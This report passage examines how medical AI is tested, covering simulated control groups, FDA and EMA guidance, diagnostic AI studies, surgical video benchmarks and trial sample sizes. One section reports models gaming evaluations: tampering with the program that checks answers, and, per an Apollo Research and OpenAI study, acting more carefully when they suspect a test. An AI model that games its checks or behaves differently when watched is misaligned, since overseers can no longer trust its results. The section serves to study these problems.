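Replacing the control group with predictions removes this protection. Suppose patients taking an ineffective lung drug lose 100 mL of lung capacity in a year, but a model trained on old records predicts a loss of 150 mL. For simplicity, let *b* be 1.

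| Analysis | Drug group | Comparison group | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised, no adjustment | Loses 100 mL | Loses 100 mL | 0 mL |
| Randomised, adjusted | 50 mL better than predicted | 50 mL better than predicted | 0 mL |
| Simulated controls | Loses 100 mL | Loses 150 mL (predicted) | 50 mL |

In the randomised trial, the model's error affects both groups and cancels out, but with simulated controls it makes the treatment look more beneficial than it is. Recruiting more patients would only make researchers more confident in the wrong answer. Using equal numbers of real and simulated controls would halve the error from 50 mL to 25 mL.

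Simulated controls are easier to defend when a disease is rare, its course is predictable and the drug's effect is very large. If almost everyone with a disease dies within a year and most treated patients survive, an error of a few percentage points in predicted survival hardly matters. When a trial adjusts its results for patients' predicted outcomes, the predictions must use only data from before treatment. Otherwise, the drug could change the predictions and the adjustment could hide a real effect. Adjustment also can't fix a trial that measures the wrong endpoint.

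### The FDA's credibility framework

The FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) sets out seven steps for judging whether a model's output is good enough evidence for a decision about a drug. Its main example is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, all participants stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, and the company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home.

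1. The company defines the question, which here is who can safely skip the hospital stay.
2. It defines the context of use, meaning what the model does and what other evidence counts. Here the model alone decides, using laboratory values and other data from before the dose.
3. It assesses the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. Both are high here, so the risk is high.
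4. It plans how to show that the model is credible, including how it will describe the training data and test the model on independent data.
5. It carries out the plan.
6. It reports the results and any departures from the plan.
7. The company or the FDA decides whether the model is adequate. If it isn't, the company can add other evidence, test more rigorously or add data, introduce safeguards, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the proposed use.

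In a second example, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of a drug. A mistake could lead to a wrong dose, so the consequence is high. Because staff also measure a sample from each batch, the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

The draft sets no pass mark. Suppose 1,000 people take the first drug, 20 of them will have the reaction, and the model flags 90% of those 20. Two people would then have a life-threatening reaction at home. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on how quickly they could get treatment, so the company would need to test the emergency arrangements as well as the model.

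Adding a person reduces the model's influence only if that person can reach a different conclusion. When a person is involved in the decision, the draft advises companies to test the person and the AI together. According to Mondaq, the FDA sent a warning letter in April 2026 to a manufacturer that had used AI to write drug specifications and manufacturing procedures. The manufacturer's representatives reportedly said they hadn't known about certain requirements because the AI tool had not flagged them.

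The framework doesn't cover drug discovery. A company doesn't have to show the FDA that the research agent that proposed its drug was credible, because it has to test the drug anyway. This is reasonable for one drug, but if agents lead companies to test many more weak candidates in trials, more volunteers will take drugs that don't work.

The framework is also non-binding and still a draft. Drug Discovery News listed it as "still pending finalization" in July 2026, and searches up to November found no final version. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA plans further guidance on AI-based systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations. But the departures of the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer have made the timetable uncertain, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau,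 2026).

The FDA now uses "super intelligence" on its newer pages as a new name for AI in general (FDA, 2026), following an executive order of September 2026. The label is therefore not evidence that a system outperforms experts.

### The joint American and European principles

On 14 January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten principles for using AI in drug development. FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* lists them:

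- human-centric design
- a risk-based approach
- adherence to standards
- a clear context of use
- multidisciplinary expertise
- data governance and documentation
- good practice in model design and development
- risk-based performance assessment
- life cycle management
- clear, essential information

Several of the ten principles match steps in the FDA's draft, such as defining the context of use and scaling the tests to the risk. The principles are broader in scope, because the EMA describes them as covering evidence from early research onwards, but they are much less specific. A company could accept all ten and still disagree with a regulator about whether simulated patients can replace a control group.

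McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* notes that the principles are not formal guidance. Both agencies intend to build on them, and the EMA says work on an EU guideline has begun.

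## What tests of superhuman performance show and what they miss

The strongest claims that AI outperforms doctors are about diagnosis, not surgery, partly because diagnosis is easier to test. Researchers can give the same written case to 20 doctors, which they can't do with an operation.

### Microsoft's teaching cases

Microsoft reported the widest gap between AI and doctors in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). The study turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive exercise. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals findings only on request. If the doctor or AI system orders a test that the original doctors never did, the gatekeeper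 returns a made-up but plausible result. Another model grades the diagnosis.

In Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors with different jobs, such as challenging the favoured diagnosis or objecting to expensive tests. Microsoft compared it with 17 primary care doctors and four hospital generalists from the US and UK, who had a median of 12 years' experience. They each attempted an average of 36 of the 56 most recent cases. They could order as many tests as they liked, but Microsoft told them not to use search engines, other online sources or AI, because the original cases are online.

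| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The AI figures cover all 304 cases. The systems tended to do better on the 56 that the doctors saw, so the choice of cases does not explain the gap between the systems and the doctors. Most of the accuracy came from o3, and MAI-DxO mainly reduced the cost.

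The choice of doctors probably explains part of the gap. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist. Nori and colleagues accept that no single doctor could master such a range of cases, and ask whether the right comparison is a whole hospital team. They also point out that none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the test could not measure false positives. A system that diagnosed rare diseases too readily could do well on these cases and still recommend biopsies for healthy people.

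### Second opinions in an emergency department

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's older o1 models on written cases and real hospital records. Their 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the version *Science* published in April 2026 is titled *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*.

On five written cases about treatment decisions, o1-preview scored a median of 89%. Doctors in an earlier study, who could use the internet and medical reference works, scored 34%. On six diagnostic cases the scores were 97% and 74%, but this difference was not statistically significant. In another set of cases, o1-preview did not list significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. This may be the most important of the three results for patient safety.

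The hospital test used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The o1 model and two senior internal medicine doctors read the same text from three points in each patient's visit and listed up to five possible diagnoses. The figures below, converted from the published percentages, are the numbers of patients for whom the list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

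| Point in the visit | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 51 of 76 | 42 | 38 |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 55 of 76 | 47 | 40 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 of 76 | 60 | 53 |

o1's lead was widest at triage, when the least information was available, and was significant only at the first two points. These results are good evidence that the model could offer a useful second opinion on a written record.

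The study is weaker evidence about emergency care. The two doctors never saw the patients and were not emergency specialists. According to the preprint, the hospital later admitted every patient in the sample, so the test included nobody whom a doctor should have sent home. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues note that emergency decisions often depend more on how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately than on the exact diagnosis. They add that their cases don't represent specialties such as surgery.

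Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the study did not analyse which patients the model got wrong. The model's errors could be concentrated among older people or those who don't speak English.

### From actors to patients

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) talks to patients directly. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), it diagnosed patient actors more accurately than primary care doctors did, but all the consultations were by text chat, which the doctors were not used to.

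*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer version of AMIE, which works by video, with 10 American primary care doctors on 100 scenarios performed by 15 actors. Unlike Microsoft's test, it included some scenarios with no current disease. A separate group of doctors rated AMIE as good as or better than the primary care doctors at history-taking, diagnosis, treatment planning and physical examination. The actors preferred the human doctors for rapport.

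AMIE has no face, so the doctors had to keep their cameras off to make the comparison equal, which took away something they normally use to build rapport. The scenarios also favoured signs that actors can imitate, such as a limp or a wince, over signs they can't, such as yellow skin from liver disease. Nagda and colleagues report that AMIE still has trouble with precise anatomical locations, subtle emotions and fast movements.

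AMIE has also been tested with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with it by text before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, but stepped in three times to clarify or correct something. AMIE listed the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointments, and ranked it first for 55.

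Eight doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinic's own staff, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but judged the staff's plans more practical and cost-effective.

The comparison favored the clinic's staff in some ways and AMIE in others. The staff could examine patients and had access to AMIE's conversation and list of possible diagnoses, although some had no time to read them. About a quarter of the appointments were with doctors still in training. Nursing staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints.

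AI had a fourfold advantage on Microsoft's written cases, a moderate one on emergency records and no clear advantage in the clinic. The studies used different models and doctors, and the clinic study used older Gemini models than the video study, so the results don't form a clean trend. But they fit the idea that written cases leave out much of what doctors are good at. None of the studies tested whether AI improved patients' recovery, which would take a clinical trial.

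### When experts write the answer key

Tests of a system's diagnoses usually rely on medical experts for the reference answers. This works well when the experts are clearly better than the system, but it becomes unreliable when the system may be better than they are.

Suppose a panel of experts decides whether each of 1,000 patients has a disease and is wrong about 100 of them. The table shows how three systems would score.

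| System | Truly correct | Score against the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1,000 | 900 |
| Makes 50 of the panel's 100 mistakes and no others | 950 | 950 |
| Makes all of the panel's mistakes and no others | 900 | 1,000 |

The test ranks the systems in exactly the wrong order. No system can score above 900 without sharing some of the panel's mistakes. Developers often train systems on labels from similar experts, so a system may well learn the mistakes the test can't detect.

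The problem is especially hard to avoid in surgery, because no laboratory test shows where a surgeon should have cut. In their study of how researchers test surgical AI, Reinke and colleagues report that even trained raters often disagree about when one stage of an operation ends and the next begins. If two surgeons agree on the labels for only 85% of video frames, a system that matches one of them on 95% has learned that surgeon's habits and isn't necessarily better than either surgeon at recognising the stages.

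Pathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope, can provide a more independent check and reveal a tumour that every radiologist missed. But doctors take tissue only from patients they are worried about. If an AI system flags a spot that the doctors consider harmless, they won't take a biopsy, and the test may count a correct warning as a false alarm. Later scans of those patients would help to show whether the warning was correct.

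Later outcomes are closer to what patients care about. In the Boston emergency study, two doctors determined each final diagnosis from the whole medical record, including follow-up visits, so they had much more information than the model or the doctors it was compared with. But the same two doctors also graded the diagnosis lists, so if they had misread a record, they would have marked a correct diagnosis as wrong.

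Outcomes can also mislead, because treatment changes them. If a system predicts a bowel leak and the surgeon prevents it, the prediction looks wrong. Some complaints also clear up before anyone finds the cause. In the AMIE clinic study, three doctors reviewed the records eight weeks later, but a diagnostic test had confirmed the diagnosis for only 46 of the 98 patients. For the other 52, the reference diagnosis was a clinician's judgement. Many of those clinicians had probably read AMIE's list before seeing the patient, so AMIE may have influenced some of the reference diagnoses it was later scored against. Its accuracy was somewhat higher for those 52 patients, although they may have had easier complaints.

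In blinded adjudication, reviewers judge each answer without knowing whether it came from a person or a machine. This keeps prejudice for or against AI from affecting their judgments, as long as they can't guess the source. In the emergency study, the researchers hid the source by spelling out abbreviations and cutting every list to five diagnoses. One grader couldn't tell the source of 84% of the lists, and the other couldn't tell the source of 94%.

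Blinding doesn't correct mistakes that the whole profession shares, so reviewers also need new evidence, such as a repeat scan. They should check some cases where the AI and the experts agreed, as well as those where they differed. In the example above, the third system never disagrees with the panel, so a review of disagreements alone would find none of its 100 mistakes.

### Why thousands of video frames can be a small sample

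Even with reliable reference answers, researchers can overstate how much a test has shown. Reinke and colleagues spent three years working with 92 experts from 68 institutions to identify how tests of surgical video AI go wrong. They used a Delphi process, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They listed 18 common pitfalls and 124 recommendations.

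They then looked for these pitfalls in the 46 papers from the 2023 conference whose small training sets came up earlier. The test sets were even smaller, with a median of 22 videos. Only one paper gave confidence intervals, which show the range of values that are reasonably compatible with the data. In 80% of the papers, the researchers didn't put their results in context, for example by comparing them with human performance. Without such a comparison, a paper can't support a claim of superhuman performance.

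A single reviewer did a simpler check of 89 papers from the 2025 conference and found little improvement. The share of papers that did not make clear whether the developers had kept the test data untouched rose from 37% to 74%.

A test set of 22 videos may contain many thousands of frames, but frames from the same operation are not separate tests, because they show the same patient, surgeon and camera. If a system misidentifies an artery in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, so the second mistake adds almost no information.

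Statisticians can estimate how much this matters. If each video contributes *m* frames, and ρ is the correlation between the system's scores on two frames from the same video, the confidence interval for the average score should be wider by a factor of about

√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

One of the datasets that Reinke and colleagues analysed has 2,231 frames from ten operations, or about 223 per operation. If the correlation were only 0.02, the formula would give a factor of 2.3, and the 2,231 frames would be equivalent to about 410 independent ones.

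The team measured the effect by repeatedly drawing random samples from the data in two ways. The first treated every frame as independent, while the second chose whole operations and then frames within them. The second method gives the correct confidence intervals, which were 2.1 to 2.3 times as wide as the first method's for software that outlines instruments and 7.2 to 13.3 times as wide for software that recognises surgical actions. At the top of that range, a score that seemed accurate to within 1 percentage point could be uncertain by 13 points, which is enough to erase an apparent lead over surgeons.

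### What an average leaves out

A precise average can still hide a dangerous weakness. Researchers often score outlining software by the Dice coefficient. If *A* is the area that the software outlines and *B* is the correct area, the score is

2 × (area shared by *A* and *B*) / (area of *A* + area of *B*)

Scores range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. When Reinke and colleagues looked separately at frames where instruments crossed, the median score across seven algorithms was 0.34 lower than on the full dataset, and for one algorithm it was 0.52 lower. Smoke and motion blur caused smaller drops.

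Only 260 of the 2,231 frames showed crossed instruments. If the average score on those frames were 0.34 below the overall average, including them would lower the overall average by less than 0.05. A reader who saw only the overall score would have little reason to suspect a problem, although instruments often cross when a surgeon ties a knot or works in a tight space.

The way researchers average results can change which system ranks first. Reinke and colleagues ranked ten algorithms by averaging their results in different ways, for example by frame, by operation or by stage of the operation. The original winner lost first place in 80% of the alternative rankings. Researchers therefore need to choose the averaging method before they see the results.

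Most of the 2023 papers also used measures that score each video frame separately and so ignore when mistakes happen. Suppose software labels the artery correctly in 95% of frames, but the label flickers on and off as the surgeon is about to cut. It would get the same score as software that made the same number of mistakes while the surgeon was changing instruments.

Better test scores may not lead to better care. Reinke and colleagues cite software for finding bowel polyps that had shown better results on the standard detection measures. In a randomised trial in community practice, it did not help doctors find more adenomas, the growths that can turn into cancer. It led to more irrelevant findings and longer procedures.

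### When a model undermines its own test

Besides flaws in test design, a capable model's own behaviour can distort results, most simply when it reproduces answers memorised from its training data. To check for memorisation, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues compared o1-preview's results on journal cases published before and after its training data ended. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but the percentages imply only 34 later cases, too few to rule out a modest effect.

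A model can also exploit the scoring. Suppose a model solves 60 out of 100 programming tasks properly, fails 20, and passes the other 20 by tampering with the program that checks its answers. Its score is 80% if the testers count those 20 as successes, 60% if they count them as failures, and 75% if they leave them out. None of these figures shows how many of the 20 tasks the model could have solved without tampering.

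METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, encountered this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It did not consider the resulting figures robust.

Two weaknesses in Microsoft's diagnostic exercise could have inflated MAI-DxO's score. The gatekeeper had access to each diagnosis, so a cleverly worded question might have made it reveal the answer. MAI-DxO also used the same model, o3, that marked the answers, so the marking might have been biased towards its answers. Nori and colleagues checked for both problems. Doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Doctors also re-marked 112 diagnoses and disagreed with o3's marks on only five, four of which had been too strict. Neither weakness is likely to explain MAI-DxO's lead.

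It is harder to guard against a model detecting that it is being tested, in which case it may behave more carefully than in ordinary use. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported on trying to train models not to break rules covertly. After the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they suspected a test. Covert actions became less frequent when the researchers strengthened that suspicion and more frequent when they weakened it. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred only because the models suspected they were being tested.

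Neither METR's work nor the Apollo study was a medical test. SRT-H and similar robots map images to movements, and there is no evidence that they can recognise a test. A future robot controlled by a general-purpose model might be able to, since a dead organ held up by a clamp looks very different from a living patient. Hospitals could reduce the risk by testing such a system on the same images and records it receives in routine work, and by preventing it from accessing the scoring program.

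## How much clinical evidence is needed before use

SRT-H clipped and cut correctly on all eight of its test organs. Some of the worst surgical complications occur in only a few cases per thousand, so eight successes are almost no evidence about how often the system would cause them.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a robot fails in a share *p* of operations and each operation is independent of the others. Its chance of completing *n* operations without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

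*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *n* is large, this is close to 3/*n*.

| Operations in a row without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A robot that failed on 31% of organs would have a 5% chance of passing an eight-organ test. The 31% bound applies only to the tasks tested, and SRT-H was tested on clipping and cutting dead tissue that people had already cleared.

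The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble later ones, that the robot stays the same and that someone notices every failure. It also assumes that the developers fixed the number of cases in advance. A robot that fails one time in ten has a 43% chance of passing an eight-organ test. If its developers can run the test twice and report the better result, the chance rises to 68%.

### The case of bile duct injury

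In gallbladder removal, surgeons most fear cutting or clipping the main bile duct, which may require another operation to join the duct to the bowel. *Outcome trends and safety measures after 30 years of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* pooled published studies and found major injuries in 0.28% of patients. In *2020 WSES guidelines for the detection and management of bile duct injury*, De’Angelis, Catena and colleagues (2021) give major injury rates of 0.1% for planned keyhole operations and 0.3% for emergencies, or 0.4% and 0.8% including minor injuries.

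The rate of bile duct injury may now be lower. *Contemporary Outcomes of Cholecystectomy* (2026) covers 516,372 hospital patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for people over 65. After adjustment for the patients' risk, their rate fell from 0.19% in 2011 to 0.12% in 2021.

The number of patients per group needed to show that a robot has a lower rate than surgeons is approximately

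*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the surgeons' injury rate and *p*₂ the robot's. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 to 80% power.

| What researchers want to show | Surgeons' rate 0.3% | Surgeons' rate 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's rate is no higher than the surgeons' known rate, from a run without injuries | 1,000 patients | 2,500 patients |
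| The robot does not double the rate, in a randomised trial | 5,200 per group | 13,100 per group |
| The robot halves the rate, in a randomised trial | 15,660 per group | 39,200 per group |

The middle row assumes that the robot and the surgeons are equally safe. Both trial rows assume two equal groups, complete follow-up and random assignment of individual patients. If a trial assigned whole hospitals to the robot or to surgeons, with 100 patients at each hospital, a correlation of only 0.01 between patients at the same hospital would double the number of patients needed.

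A robot that injured patients at half the surgeons' rate (0.15% instead of 0.3%) would have only a 22% chance of passing the test in the first row, which requires 1,000 operations without an injury. A fairer plan would allow for a few injuries and enrol more patients. With one injury, it takes about 1,580 patients to bring the upper bound on the injury rate down to 0.3%.

Researchers also have to look for injuries long after the operation. According to de’Angelis and colleagues, surgeons recognise only about a quarter of bile duct injuries while operating. If researchers stopped looking when the patient left the operating room, 1,000 operations with no recognised injury would be compatible with a true injury rate of about 1.2%, four times the rate they were trying to rule out.

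Human surgeons' records have the same weakness. *A single-center experience of over 600 cases of robotic cholecystectomy*, a study of surgeon-controlled robots, reports no major bile duct injury in any of the three patient groups it compares. Even 600 operations without an injury would leave an upper bound of 0.5% on the injury rate, which is above the usual range of 0.08–0.3% that the study gives for keyhole surgery.

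### Simulation, near misses and intermediate measures

No developer is likely to start with a trial of 30,000 people, so other evidence has to justify operating on the first patients. A simulator can run a million gallbladder removals, including some with rare anatomy that a hospital might see once a year. Simulation is the cheapest way to find a robot's obvious faults, but a million runs without an injury put an upper bound on the injury rate only for simulated patients. Suppose the simulator omits a kind of inflammation that occurs in 1% of real patients, and the robot injures the bile duct in 30% of them. These patients alone would give the robot an overall injury rate of at least 0.3%, however many simulated runs it had completed.

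Near misses are more common than injuries, so researchers can compare them in fewer patients. A near miss might be a robot moving its scissors towards the main bile duct until the surgeon stops it. If near misses happened in 4% of surgeons' operations and 2% of the robot's, about 1,140 patients per group would be enough to show the difference. A robot with fewer near misses could still cause more injuries, because a surgeon may notice and correct nearly all of their own mistakes, while a robot that has misidentified the duct will carry on unless someone intervenes. Observers also have to agree on what counts as a near miss, and they may watch a robot more closely than a colleague.

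Trials could use the critical view of safety, in which the surgeon sees exactly two tubes, as an intermediate measure. De'Angelis and colleagues report that surgeons easily achieve a complete view in only half of operations. A trial would need only about 385 patients per group to show a rise in that share from 50% to 60%.

The guideline strongly recommends this view but rates the evidence behind it as low quality. The view may be linked with safety partly because it is easier to obtain in patients whose anatomy is already clear. When the gallbladder is badly inflamed and surgeons can't get the view, the guideline advises them to consider a safer alternative, such as removing only part of the organ. A robot that kept dissecting until it had the view would score better on this measure than a cautious surgeon but might well injure more patients.

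### From the bench to a randomised trial

Each stage of testing exposes patients to more risk than the last and answers a question that the previous one could not.

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bench and simulation | The robot works as designed and copes with known hazards | Hazards that nobody modelled |
| Ex vivo tissue | It can handle real tissue of varying shape | Bleeding, breathing and healing |
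| Live animals | It can operate while tissue moves and bleeds | Human anatomy and disease, and rare failures |
| Silent running beside clinicians | Its choices resemble surgeons' choices for real patients | What would have happened if it had acted |
| First patients | It has no common, serious fault in selected patients | Whether it is better than surgeons, and rare harms |
| Randomised trial | How its results compare with surgeons' | Very rare or late harms, and results in other hospitals |

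Animal studies can't establish safety through sample size alone. Even after 59 animals without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 5%. Researchers therefore learn more by creating difficult situations, such as a bleed, than by repeating easy operations.

The first patients can protect later ones if researchers agree in advance when to stop. Suppose surgeons injure the duct in 0.3% of operations, and a study of 300 patients will stop if the robot causes four injuries. The chance of stopping depends on the robot's true rate:

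| Robot's true injury rate | Chance that the study stops |
|---|---|
| 0.3%, the same as surgeons | 1% |
| 0.9%, three times as high | 29% |
| 3%, ten times as high | 98% |

A study of this size would almost certainly catch a disastrous robot but would probably miss one that tripled the injury rate. This supports moving to a randomised trial after the first few hundred patients, rather than to general use.

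Surgeons and researchers first published the IDEAL framework for new operations in 2009. It is named after its five stages: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. In the idea stage, surgeons report their first patients, including failures. During development, a few surgeons refine the technique, reporting every patient in order and every change. In the exploration stage, more surgeons take part, agree on what the operation consists of and record their learning curves. Assessment usually involves a randomised trial. In the long-term stage, registries track patients for years to find rare or late harms. A later version for devices adds a stage before the first patient.

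DECIDE-AI, from 2022, is a reporting guideline for the first small studies in which clinicians use an AI system's advice on real patients. It covers the users and their training, how often users agreed with the system, what errors occurred and whether the software changed during the study. In 2020, SPIRIT-AI added AI items to the standard checklist for trial plans, and CONSORT-AI did the same for trial reports. Both cover the exact version of the software, how it handles poor-quality input, what skills its users need and how its output affects care. CONSORT-AI also calls for an analysis of the system's errors, which was missing from the emergency department study that compared o1 with two doctors.

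None of these documents specifies how low a robot's failure rate must be before it may move to the next stage. DECIDE-AI assumes that a person acts on the system's advice, so a study of an autonomous robot would need to report more, such as every time a person took over and what the robot was about to do at that moment. Khanna and colleagues call on regulators to specify standard measures for autonomous surgical robots and a clear pathway to clinical trials, with an emphasis on patients' outcomes.

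### A large trial in breast screening

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, shows what it takes to measure a rare outcome properly. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual practice, in which two radiologists read every scan. According to Lund University, software in the AI group gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

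The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that didn't find them but before the next one is due (or within two years of a woman's last screening).

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested for non-inferiority, which means ruling out a result worse than usual practice by more than a set margin, here 20%. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI-supported screening to the rate with usual practice was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was below 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers.

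The trial passed narrowly. The rates imply roughly 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. With so few cancers, identical results in the two groups would have given an upper limit of about 1.3, and the trial would have failed. Showing that a difference as small as the observed one is real would take nearly 600,000 women per group.

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity can rise without helping patients, for example if the software helps radiologists find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. However, the gain appeared in invasive cancers and not in those confined to the milk ducts or lobules, and the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89). The clearest benefit is to staff. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which AI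 reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

An autonomous robot would be harder to test to this standard. A 20% margin on a bile duct injury rate of 0.3% would require about 130,000 patients per group. Surgeons would have to accept a wider margin or measure a more common outcome, such as all serious complications, which affected 7.0% of the Medicare patients in 2021. In MASAI, at least one radiologist also read every scan, so the trial is evidence for AI working with radiologists, not for AI working alone. A second look would help less in surgery than in reading scans, because a cut can't be undone.

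### Mixed results in polyp detection

Software that marks polyps on live colonoscopy video is perhaps the most heavily tested AI in medicine. Trials usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the software raised this rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 trials with 38,986 patients and found increases of 15–26% over ordinary colonoscopy with three commercial systems.

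Some individual trials found no gain. Wei, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of computer aided detection during colonoscopy in the community (AI-SEE)*, randomly assigned 769 patients at four American community centres to colonoscopy with or without the software. Doctors found adenomas in 35.9% of patients with the software and 37.2% without it. With the software, they also removed more growths that were neither adenomas nor serrated polyps (another kind that can become cancerous), 0.90 per patient instead of 0.51. A 95% confidence interval for the change in the adenoma detection rate runs from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of 5 or 6. The average gain of 8 points from the pooled trials lies outside it, so the trial's small size doesn't fully explain the lack of a gain.

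Community practice doesn't explain it either. In *Computer-aided polyp detection multicenter international randomized controlled study*, Leggett, Plowman and colleagues (2026) tested different software on 1,407 people, 86% of them in community clinics. Doctors found significantly more adenomas per colonoscopy with the software (0.74) than without it (0.60). The share of people with at least one adenoma detected was also higher with the software, at 42.9% compared with 38.9%, but the researchers did not count this difference as statistically significant. In an analysis they added afterwards, they found a benefit only in the community clinics.

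The doctors' own skill may matter more than the setting. In a trial reported in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, doctors who already found many adenomas had a detection rate of 54.7% with the software and 53.9% without it. In *Evaluation of computer aided detection during colonoscopy among Veterans* (2023), doctors with high detection rates found fewer adenomas with the software. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, another pooled analysis, reports a gain among beginners. But skill doesn't fully explain the results, since *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* found almost no difference (38.4% and 37.7%) among experienced doctors whose detection rate was much lower.

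Even a real gain in adenoma detection might not prevent many cancers. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, 2026) found a significant increase in only one exploratory subgroup. That increase came from tiny adenomas and led to more frequent follow-up.

A trial of a supervised surgical robot tests the robot and its supervisors together, so success with a few leading surgeons would be weak evidence of how well the robot would work in a small hospital. But even if leading surgeons gain nothing from the robot, it might still help patients whose local surgeon does few such operations. A trial therefore needs to include ordinary hospitals and surgeons of varying experience, with enough patients to report results separately for each type of hospital and level of experience.

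### Learning curves and changing software

Surgeons often get their worst results in their first operations with a new tool, which makes early comparisons unfair to the tool and dangerous for patients. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025) compared gallbladder removal in Medicare patients with and without a surgeon-controlled robot. Bile duct injuries that required reconstruction within a year occurred in 0.72% of patients treated with the robot and 0.23% of those who had ordinary keyhole surgery. Even low-risk patients treated with the robot had a higher injury rate (0.47%) than high-risk patients treated without it (0.33%).

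Mullens and colleagues had no data on surgeons' experience but suspect it matters. They cite a study in which surgeons needed 300 to 450 robotic gallbladder removals to match their injury rate in keyhole surgery, and most had done fewer than ten.

By contrast, a newer study found a lower rate of bile duct injury with robotic surgery. The American College of Surgeons' *Robotic Cholecystectomy May Reduce Bile Duct Injury in Complex Cases* (2026) summarises the records of 23,513 patients at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, and reports injuries in 0.65% of robotic patients and 1.02% of keyhole patients. The study accounted for surgeons' experience and the severity of disease. It probably also used a broader definition of injury, since its keyhole rate is more than four times the Medicare rate.

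Both studies were retrospective, and surgeons had chosen the method for each patient, so confounding could affect either result. Surgeons have used these robots for years and still disagree about whether robotic surgery makes this injury more or less likely. If an autonomous robot entered general use without a randomised trial, a similar dispute would probably follow.

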